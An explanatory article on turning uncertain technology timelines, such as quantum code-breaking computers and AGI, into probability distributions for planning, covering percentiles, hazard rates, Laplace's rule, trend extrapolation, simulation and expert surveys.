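# Expressing uncertain technology timelines as probability distributions for planning decisions

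## What a probability distribution over an arrival date says

Organisations often have to prepare for a technology before anyone can say when it will exist. A bank has to replace its encryption before somebody builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one able to break that encryption. A government may want rules in force before AI systems can carry out most AI research on their own. These preparations take years, so organisations have to set deadlines for them now.

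Forecasters cannot say when an event will happen, but they can give a probability for each date on which it might happen and a probability that it never will. Together, these probabilities are called a timeline distribution, and the unknown date is called the arrival date.

In conversation, people usually reduce the distribution to one number. Suppose a planner who needs three years to prepare for a technology asks an expert when it will arrive, and the expert says "about ten years". The planner still does not know how likely the technology is to arrive before preparations are finished. An expert who thinks arrival before year eight is almost impossible could give this answer, and so could one who sees a one-in-five chance of arrival within three years. It is also unclear whether ten years is the most likely date, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, or some kind of average. The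 answer also omits the chance that the technology never arrives and does not specify what would count as arrival.

### One curve, read from either side

In a made-up example, an expert believes a technology has a 10% probability of never arriving. If it does arrive, the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 9 years and a log standard deviation of 0.9. The expert could fairly round this belief to "about ten years".

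"Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution is therefore symmetrical in ratios but not in years. If the technology arrives at all, a wait of 3 years or less (a third of the 9-year median) is exactly as likely as a wait of 27 years or more (three times the median). Moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.5 (e to the power 0.9), so if the technology arrives, there is a roughly two-thirds chance that it does so between 3.7 and 22 years from now.

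Cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a given date. In the example it comes from the formula

F(t) = 0.9 × Φ( ln(t/9) / 0.9 )

where t is the number of years from now and Φ is the standard normal cumulative function, which any spreadsheet provides. The two 0.9s have nothing to do with each other. The one in front is the chance that the technology ever arrives, and the one inside the brackets is the log standard deviation.

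For year 3, the natural logarithm of 3/9 is −1.099. Dividing by 0.9 gives −1.22, so year 3 lies 1.22 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. Φ(−1.22) is 0.111, and multiplying by the 0.9 chance of any arrival gives 0.10, or 10%.

| Years from now | Cumulative probability | Chance of arrival in the following year, if none so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% |
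| 6 | 29% | 8% |
| 10 | 49% | 7% |
| 20 | 73% | 5% |
| Ever | 90% | |

A planner can use this table to look up the probability of arrival by a given date, or the date by which arrival reaches a given probability. If the clock starts at the beginning of 2027, the end of 2030 is year 4, and the probability of arrival by then is 17%. The probability reaches 10% at year 3, the end of 2029, which is therefore called the 10th percentile date. The 5th percentile date in the example is year 2.1, the 25th is year 5.3 and the 75th is year 21.5. There is no 90th percentile date, because the curve approaches 90% without ever reaching it.

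Two people can quote very different years from the same distribution without disagreeing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a newspaper could have reported either year as what experts expect. The figures are now dated, but they also show that different points on a distribution can shift by different amounts. A year earlier, the two dates were 2029 and 2060, so the 10% date became two years earlier and the 50% date thirteen years earlier.

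Three percentile dates convey much of a distribution's shape. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first two dates are seven years apart and the last two are eleven, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates, like the invented one.

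### Median, mode, hazard rate and mean

The median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which the technology is as likely as not to have arrived. In the example it is year 10.2, which is later than 9 because the lognormal part describes only the cases in which the technology arrives. The median is the usual one-number summary, but it is a poor date to plan on when being late is much worse than being early.

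The mode is the single most likely date, where the distribution peaks. In the example it is year 4, six years before the median. Arrival in year 4 is still unlikely, because no twelve-month period in the example has as much as a 7% chance, and the probability of arrival by the end of that year is only 17%. A long late tail makes the median later but doesn't move the peak, so the two can be far apart in any distribution of this general shape.

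Confusing a distribution's mode (its peak) with its median (its midpoint) can make a forecast look contradictory. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tabulates both modes and medians for two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. One reader saw the years 2029 and 2028 for AGI and 2030 and 2033 for a "superhuman coder", and asked how a machine that can do everything could arrive before one that can only program. The AI Futures Project answered that the AGI years were modes and the coder years were medians. Neither forecaster had predicted that AGI would come first. Several newspapers had made much the same mistake as the reader.

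The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next short period, given that the event has not happened yet. The last column of the table shows it year by year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model of AGI that uses this rate. Each calendar year counts as one trial with the same probability p of success, and the modeller estimates p from the fact that every trial so far has failed. With a constant yearly hazard p, the cumulative probability after n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 6.7%, the median falls at year 10, almost exactly where it falls in the invented example. An expert with either distribution would therefore say "about ten years", but the chance of arrival within three years is 19% with the constant hazard and 10% in the example.

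The example's hazard starts below 1% in the first year, climbs to about 8% around years five to nine, and then falls. The rise fits a technology that still has obstacles to clear. The later fall occurs because two decades without arrival are evidence that something is badly wrong with the idea, even though one might expect the technology to become more and more "due". By year 20, the expert's initial 10% chance of "never" has grown to 37%, because it makes up 10 of the remaining 27 percentage points.

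That 10% chance of "never" affects the mean more, making it either infinite or undefined. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of every possible waiting time multiplied by its probability. If one treats "never" as an infinite wait, the mean is infinite, and if one assigns it no waiting time, the mean is undefined. Even a 0.1% chance of "never" has this effect. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about everyday talk of "a two-year timeline", which a newcomer might take for an average. Its examples of how AGI might never come are an unrelated catastrophe and an indefinite ban, and neither is so unlikely that its probability can be treated as zero.

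The post offers two repairs. One is the conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where the technology arrives. The other is the median or another percentile, which is the post's guess at what most people have in mind, since forecasting sites that define their number generally define it that way. The percentile is safer because the conditional mean can make the technology look closer when the expert has become less confident in it. In the invented example, the conditional mean is 13.5 years. If the expert decides that the arrivals later than year 27, which carry 10% of the probability, will never happen, the chance of "never" doubles to 20% and the conditional mean falls to 9.5 years. The median and all earlier percentile dates stay the same.

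### What has to happen for the technology to have "arrived"

Each of these numbers applies to a specific event, and a small change in how the event is defined can shift the forecast by years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives one forecaster's probabilities for several similar milestones. "Parity" in AI research means that a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers and programmers than to go back to the AI of 2020. The forecaster gives this a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and gives full automation, where firing all those people would slow the work by only about 5%, a 26% chance. The median date for parity in AI research is early 2031, but for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, including factories and mines, it is late 2034. All these forecasts come from one person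 with one view of the world, and any of them could be labelled "AI timelines".

A forecast should first specify whether the event is a capability or its use. The 2023 survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the Oxford researcher compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. He guesses that it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A ministry worried about unemployment should therefore forecast deployment, while a bank worried about its encryption should forecast capability, since one working machine in a laboratory is enough to do the harm.

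A related error, also on Ord's list, is to forecast what "could" happen instead of what will. Redwood Research's forecaster says that the probabilities mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, and wonders whether that is a mistake. It need not be, if that assumption is stated wherever the probabilities are cited. A legislator deciding whether to intervene may well want to know what happens without intervention, but a company that can't influence that decision needs a probability that accounts for possible government action.

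A forecast may give the date of a technology's public announcement rather than its arrival. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". This wording makes the question easy to settle, but the announcement may come well after the system exists. Ord says in the interview that he cannot strictly rule out that transformative AI already exists behind closed doors, though he thinks it unlikely. The owner of a code-breaking computer would have an even clearer reason to keep it secret. If the first owner in the invented example did so for two years, the 10% date for the announcement would be year 5, while the 10% date for being exposed to the machine would still be year 3. A planner who used the announcement forecast to plan for exposure would be two years late.

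Some definitions are hard to check even for people inside the company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition usefully captures how much of the work AI is doing. But no company is likely ever to face that choice, so dating the arrival would require a judgement about what managers would prefer if they did.

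This is one case of a wider disagreement over whether to forecast an event that everyone can verify or the event that the decision depends on. Ord forecasts the latter. He defines "transformative AI" as AI able to take over the world, at a time when science and technology are advancing at least twice as fast as before. He chose this definition because it marks the deadline for work on AI safety to produce results.

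The objection is that nobody could say when such a threshold had been crossed. People would argue for years over whether an AI "could" take over, much as they already argue over whether AGI is here. Offering several rough markers for the same threshold adds to the disagreement, because the markers may be reached years apart. A vague milestone also becomes less useful as it gets closer, when planners need it most.

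The defence of a loosely defined event is that a precise substitute has problems of its own. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, three forecasters gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. That question is far easier to settle, but much of its difficulty is in the last one per cent. Some remote jobs may stay human because the law requires a responsible person or because clients want a relationship, and a forecaster can spend a lot of effort on these without learning anything about the deadline for safety work. The forecaster must also estimate how long before or after the precise date the event that matters will come.

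Both sides seem right for their own purposes. Anyone who wants to score forecasters or write a trigger into a contract needs a precisely defined event. For a plan, relevance probably matters more than precision while the event is far off, because two years of ambiguity about when a threshold is crossed adds little to a distribution whose 10th and 75th percentile dates are eighteen years apart. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the early dates are only a year or two away. A sensible compromise is to name the event that the decision depends on, pick a checkable one close to it, and explicitly forecast the gap between them.

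The gap between two median arrival dates is generally not the median wait between the two events. Redwood Research's forecaster puts the median for AI that outdoes top human experts at essentially all remote work about 3.5 years after the median for parity in AI research. But the same forecaster estimates the wait itself at about 1.75 years, assuming that parity comes before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that assumption, since the second step tends to be quick if the first comes early. The rest arises because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and adding the steps together pushes the later median out by more than the typical wait. A planner who used parity as the warning and counted on 3.5 years from then would, on the forecaster's view, probably have about half that.

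## Building a distribution from past frequencies and trends

Once forecasters have defined an event, they can ask experts for its probabilities. They can also count how often comparable events have happened, extend a measured trend to the level at which the technology would work, or run a simulation that combines several uncertain estimates.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest distribution assumes that the hazard rate never changes. Suppose the chance of arrival in any short interval, given no arrival so far, is λ times the length of the interval. The probability of still waiting then shrinks by the same fraction in every interval, so it decays exponentially. The cumulative probability after t years is

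F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

This is the yearly-trial formula from the previous section with the trials made very short. To estimate λ, a forecaster divides the number of arrivals by the total number of years that all comparable cases have spent waiting, including cases that are still waiting. If three problems were solved after 20, 30 and 50 years and two others have been open for 100 years each, the estimated rate is 3/300, or 1% a year. Counting only the solved problems would give 3/100, which is three times as high.

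In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved mathematical problems to forecast for *New Scientist* when P versus NP would be solved. This problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They gave it a roughly 50% chance of a solution by 2024, but their data left out problems that were still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures, 84 of them still open. A constant hazard of 0.01 a year fitted the data about as well as more complicated models, and they put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%.

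Even 41% looks far too high under Hisano and Sornette's own model. They mention an allowance for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant hazard of 0.01 per year gives the same 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. With a constant hazard, the years already passed don't change the chance of a solution in the years left, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

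### Laplace's rule, for events that have never happened

Dividing arrivals by waiting time gives a hazard of zero for a technology that has never arrived, which can't be right. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and starts by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the average for n + k trials by the average for n trials gives the chance that the next k trials fail, given that the first n did:

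(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 20 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 − 21/22, or 4.5%. The chance over the next ten years is 1 − 21/31, or 32%. A constant annual hazard of 1/22 would give 37%. Laplace's figure is lower because each further year without success reduces the estimated annual chance of success.

The resulting distribution is very wide, with the 10th percentile 2.3 years away, the median 21 years away and the 90th percentile 189 years away.

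The weak point is the opening assumption that all values of p are equally likely. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which hardly anyone starting a difficult research programme would believe. The assumption also distorts the forecast when the forecaster allows for "never". Suppose the forecaster begins with a 10% chance that the technology is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, 20 failures would be so unlikely for a possible technology that, after they occur, the chance of impossibility rises to 70%.

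*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) replaces the 50% first-trial probability in Laplace's rule with one that the forecaster chooses. In the simplest version, if the first-trial probability is 1/m, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(m + n). Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2. Another setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

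To choose m, the forecaster looks at a reference class, a set of past cases that seem comparable. Hisano and Sornette's work on mathematical conjectures would suggest about 1/100 a year. AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020, counting from the 1956 summer workshop that launched the field. A first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Someone who thinks AGI is harder than a typical conjecture, and starts at 1/300, gets 4%. Davidson's central estimate across several versions of the model was about 8%, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

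Under Laplace's rule, the forecast depends heavily on the start date. With 5 failed years on record instead of 20, the chance of success in the next ten years is 63%, and with 70 failed years it is 12%. A forecaster can therefore change the answer substantially by arguing for a different date when people "seriously" began trying. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is 3% whether the count starts 20 or 70 years ago. The start date then makes little difference, but the answer depends heavily on the first-trial probability.

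Anyone who gives a probability of success in the next decade, and would have lowered it after a decade of failure, has in effect chosen a first-trial probability, even though nobody can observe this number. Writing it down at least lets other people disagree with it. This is a reply to a reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, who objected that the method is useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability.

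Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort or computing power instead of years, which can affect the forecast more than any other choice. Suppose effort doubles every five years and the first five years count as one trial. The first 20 years then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 trials, and the next ten contain 16 + 32 = 48. Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of success in those ten years, compared with 32% when the trials are calendar years.

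A comment on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar reasoning to the people who ask when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling before it arrives. The argument makes two large assumptions, that AGI will arrive and that today's forecaster is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask. I would not give it much weight in planning.

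### When the hazard rate jumps

Every version of this method assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that assumption failed for mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and finds no precedent for this in the history of science. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a single OpenAI release in October included proofs for 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems. At Hisano and Sornette's hazard rate of 0.01 a year, about five problems on a list of 500 would be solved each year, so that release matched about 18 years of expected progress.

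The Riemann hypothesis, a question about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. At the start of 2026, Laplace's rule would have given about a 0.6% chance of a proof that year. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude models proved it that November. Even forecasters who were free to use all the evidence still expected a proof around 2035 one week earlier, according to a comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

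Hisano and Sornette had warned that the process was too unsteady for firm conclusions, but they assumed a population of mathematicians growing by about 2% a year. In 2026, AI models were making attempts, and at a lower cost. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, and its October release contained results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, using on average about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Counting attempts instead of years would have captured part of this jump, but not the part that came from each attempt being more likely to succeed.

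A count of solved problems could not have given much warning, because the solutions came within a few months of each other. Earlier evidence came in mid-2025, when, as djbinder recalls, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

A forecaster can allow for such a change by giving it its own probability. Suppose an unsolved problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, but each year there is also a 10% chance that this rate rises permanently to 50%. The chance of a solution within five years is then 37%, compared with 5% if the rate can't change. Nearly all of that 37% comes from the 10% figure, which is a guess, rather than from the carefully counted 1%.

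Extending the new rate after a jump is also risky, because the easiest problems tend to be solved first. About nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed yielded no result in that release.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

When a technology improves measurably before it works, a forecaster can extrapolate from its rate of improvement. Suppose the technology in the invented example needs a 512-fold improvement in performance, and performance has been doubling every year. Since 512 is 2 to the power 9, this will take nine years if the trend continues exactly.

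Real trends are noisy. The usual way to represent this is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of performance rises each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The arrival date is the first time that the total rise reaches the required amount L, so statisticians call it a first-passage time. Its cumulative probability is

F(t) = Φ( (μt − L) / (K√t) ) + e^(2μL/K²) × Φ( −(μt + L) / (K√t) )

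The first term is the chance that performance is above the threshold at time t. The second adds the chance that it crossed the threshold earlier but has since fallen back below it. In the example, μ is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and L is nine times that, or 6.24. With K at 0.5, a plausible figure for such a fast-moving technology, the 10th percentile date is year 6.5 and the 90th is year 11.9. The chance of arrival by year 3 is about one in a million, whereas the invented expert gave it 10%.

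This distribution is much too narrow because it treats the growth rate as known. A forecaster with five yearly changes to average can estimate μ only with a standard error of K/√5, or about 0.22. If true growth is two standard errors faster than the estimate, the technology takes 5.5 years instead of nine. If it is two standard errors slower, the technology takes 25 years, and if it is zero, the technology arrives only by chance. Slower growth changes the arrival date more than faster growth does because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the growth rate.

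The invented expert's curve results when uncertainty about the growth rate is large and the shocks are small enough to ignore. If the doubling time is lognormal with a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 0.9, the time for nine doublings is also lognormal, with a median of nine years and the same log standard deviation. The 10% chance of "never" requires a separate assumption.

### How well trend forecasts have done

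Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For every possible past date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

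Their model implies that the variance of the forecast error, on the logarithmic scale, grows with the horizon τ in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m comes from having estimated the growth rate wrongly. At a nine-year horizon with five changes, these are 9 and 16.2, so nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the growth rate. More data helped about as much as the formula implies, up to the 16 yearly changes that they could test properly.

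The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks tended to be followed by shocks in the same direction. When Farmer and Lafond added this tendency to the model, with one strength for all technologies, the model matched the errors well across all 20 years. They chose that strength, 0.63, to fit the errors, but estimating it from the separate cost records gave only about 0.25. Still, a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit so many horizons at once.

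The forecast for solar modules used 33 yearly changes, which showed costs falling by about 10% a year. It gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Planners can also use these figures to estimate an arrival date. The chance that modules cost a third of their 2013 price or less is 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 72% in 2030. The median arrival date is therefore 11 years after 2013, but the 10th percentile is only five years after.

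The test probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to drop. Forecasters using these error bands for a new technology should therefore allow more for the chance that its trend stalls, by lengthening the late tail and raising the probability of "never".

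### Sudden gains and falling thresholds

Random walks with modest yearly shocks make sudden leaps unlikely, but leaps are common in some fields. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined a substantial advance as a gain of at least 26% in the best available products. Of the runs of such advances, 78% lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79% of the total on average, partly because periods chosen for starting with a big gain tend to have their biggest gain first. The jumps were also hard to predict. Across 204 capabilities, adding data on manufacturers and the mix of products did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

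The threshold can also change suddenly. A quantum computer needs a certain number of qubits, its basic units of information, to break a code, and a better algorithm can reduce that number. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, reports that one recent advance cut the resources needed to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by a factor of about 20 without any change in hardware.

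In the invented example, a twentyfold cut in the requirement would eliminate the need for 4.3 doublings, or 4.3 years of growth. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a cut each year, and growth otherwise follows the random walk with a known μ. The chance of arrival within five years rises from about 1% to about 15%, but the median moves by only about a year, so someone who checked only the median would hardly notice the change.

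The yearly chance of a jump is hard to estimate, but Laplace's rule offers a starting point. If a trend has held for six years, the chance that it holds for two more is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it breaks in that time. If breaks in either direction are equally likely, the chance of a sudden acceleration is 11%. The rule is only reasonable if nothing else is known about what might break the trend.

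### Simulating several uncertain inputs

Few technologies depend on a single trend. A forecaster who has ranges for several inputs can combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value from each range, works out the arrival date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the technology has arrived by a given year is the cumulative probability for that year.

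Gershteyn and Alber used a simulation to forecast when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will arrive. In their simulation, the number of physical qubits in the best machine doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years, while the number needed to break the codes halves every 4 to 20 years. Once there are enough qubits, making them work together reliably takes another 2 to 12 years. They then averaged the result with expert surveys, weighting the two equally. The combined forecast gives about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.

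The combined distribution has two peaks, because the surveys centre on 2038 to 2040 and the physical model on about 2052. Its median, near 2046, falls in the dip between them, a date that is not especially likely under either source. Gershteyn and Alber therefore recommend reading the cumulative probabilities instead of the median.

They also report that the chance by 2035 is about 8% with a quarter of the weight on the surveys and about 24% with three quarters. These figures imply that the surveys alone give about 32% and the physical model alone gives roughly zero. The one-in-six chance by 2035 is therefore about half of the surveys' figure, and the physical model contributes almost nothing to it.

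The most aggressive estimate of the requirement is just under 500,000 physical qubits, and the best machines in 2026 have about 1,100, a gap of 8.8 doublings. If qubit counts double every year and the requirement halves every four years, the gap shrinks by 1.25 doublings a year and closes in about seven years. Adding the shortest delay of two years gives mid-2035, with every input at its fastest. A more conservative estimate of the requirement, about 317 million qubits, adds another nine doublings.

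Under these ranges, hardware always doubles at least every 2.5 years, so the model's late tail also excludes a long halt in progress and a machine that never works.

### The structure of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate simulation to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive, defined as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The main quantity it projects is "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in software. The projection accounts for some of the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

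Nobody knows that level, so the modellers estimate it by extrapolating three trends: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions.

A simplified version of the uplift method starts from Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

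The 21 months depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought its method underestimated it. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the 21 months to 44. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would shorten the 21 months to 13. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a judgement about how far to trust each of these figures.

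| Input | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum hardware | About 1,000–1,200 physical qubits in the best machines | Doubles every 1.0–2.5 years |
| Qubits needed | Published calculations, from under 500,000 to about 317 million | Halves every 4–20 years |
| Delay before the qubits work reliably | None for a machine of this size | 2–12 years |
| Coding uplift | METR's measurements and staff surveys | 2 now, doubling time of 5 months, 20 needed |
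| AI company revenue | Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year | Growth slows to 5–7 times a year; revenue at arrival |
| Length of coding tasks | METR's measurements | Length that corresponds to an Automated Coder |

In both models, the evidence mostly describes the present, and the forecasters use their judgement to set future growth rates and the capability level that counts as reaching the milestone. Running the simulation 100,000 times instead of 1,000 makes the curve smoother but doesn't improve those judgements. One of the AI Futures forecasters got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, thought this was too confident, and lowered it to 60% to account for factors the model leaves out.

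### Inputs that move together

A simulation that draws each input separately can produce the wrong tails even if every input has a sensible range. Funding and talent, for instance, could speed up quantum hardware, quantum algorithms and error correction together. If all three inputs fall in the fastest tenth of Gershteyn and Alber's ranges, a CRQC arrives by the end of 2037 under the most aggressive qubit requirement. This happens in one run in 1,000 if the inputs are independent, but in one run in ten if they always move together.

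The late tail grows for the same reason. Suppose a project has two stages that together take 15 years on average, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 years, and the total follows a bell curve. If the stages are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 5 years, and the 10th and 90th percentile dates are years 8.6 and 21.4. If the stages are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 7 years, and the dates are years 6 and 24. The average is 15 years either way, so checking the middle of the distribution would not reveal that independence had been wrongly assumed.

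Trends can also be negatively correlated. If slow hardware progress pushes researchers to find algorithms that need less compute, those algorithms partly offset the delay, and sampling the two trends independently makes the tails of the timeline distribution too fat.

Separate methods can also share errors. The AI Futures Project found that its three ways of estimating the required level gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement does support some added confidence, because the modellers mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their inputs. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early.

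A modeller can represent such links by first drawing a value for a shared factor, such as the field's funding, and then drawing each input from a range that depends on that value. The modeller will usually also have to judge how strong the link is. Running the simulation once with no link and once with a strong one shows how much the early percentile dates depend on the link.

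## Asking experts and combining their answers

The simulations above rely on experts' judgements about growth rates and thresholds. A planner can also ask experts directly about the arrival date. The planner chooses the respondents, asks each for a few points on a cumulative probability curve, fits a curve to each person's points and pools the curves into one. Surveys of AI researchers and quantum physicists show that each step can change the result substantially.

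### Choosing whom to ask

Some surveys invite a whole profession. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

A low response rate matters mainly if people with particular views are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic, offered payment, sent reminders, and tested the questions on people who thought aloud while answering. They also checked who hadn't replied, and found that people who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as invitees in general. Those in this group who did reply expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents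 did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

A large survey measures a profession's average guess precisely, but the profession may be bad at guessing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts have no track record on AGI dates and that people who choose a field may be unusually optimistic about it. The sample can also miss the people closest to the newest systems. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Grace's team think their latest survey included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

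The alternative is a small panel of specialists, whom an interviewer can question at length. With so few members, each one's answer strongly affects the combined estimate. Before recruiting, a planner should list what the arrival date depends on, which for a quantum computer includes hardware, error correction, algorithms and funding. The panel needs at least one person who knows each of these areas, and it should include both people who expect the technology soon and people who expect it late.

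### Asking for points on the curve

An interviewer can fix the years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is arrival within ten years?") or fix the probabilities and ask for years ("By what year is there a 10% chance?"). The invented expert from the first section puts a 10% chance on arrival by year 3 and would say so in either format, so both would produce the same curve. Real experts rarely have a finished curve in mind. They work out an answer when asked, and the numbers in the question can influence it.

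Asking about the extremes before the middle usually works best. People who have just said "about ten years" tend to adjust too little from that number, which makes both tails too thin. An interviewer can begin by asking for the chance that the technology never arrives. The interviewer then asks for the earliest date that would not astonish the expert, and what would have to happen for the technology to arrive that soon. After a similar question about late arrival, the interviewer asks for the 10th and 90th percentile dates, and finally the median.

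An interviewer can use an imaginary bet to check whether a stated date matches what the expert believes. Suppose the expert puts the 10th percentile date for a technology's arrival at the end of 2030. The interviewer asks whether the expert would rather win a prize if the technology arrives by then or if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. An expert who would rather bet on the technology thinks it is more than 10% likely to arrive by then, so their 10th percentile date is earlier than the end of 2030.

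The questions should also cover the date the decision depends on. A planner who needs three years to prepare should ask experts about year 3 instead of inferring it from their answers about years 10 and 20.

The question must also ask for the expert's own probability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, presented the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. An expert who was sure that progress would land on the border between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect the panel to split evenly and so answer 50%. The institute later corrected its wording.

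### How wording moved AI researchers' answers

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when machines would outdo human workers at every task. A random half estimated the probability that this would happen by fixed years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities. The pooled curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 years in the fixed-year group.

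Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) tabulates the raw answers, which also show the effect. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. Grace's team had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives the two equal weight.

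Asking about jobs instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the 50% date for every occupation was 2116. The 10% dates were ten years apart. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be nearly the same.

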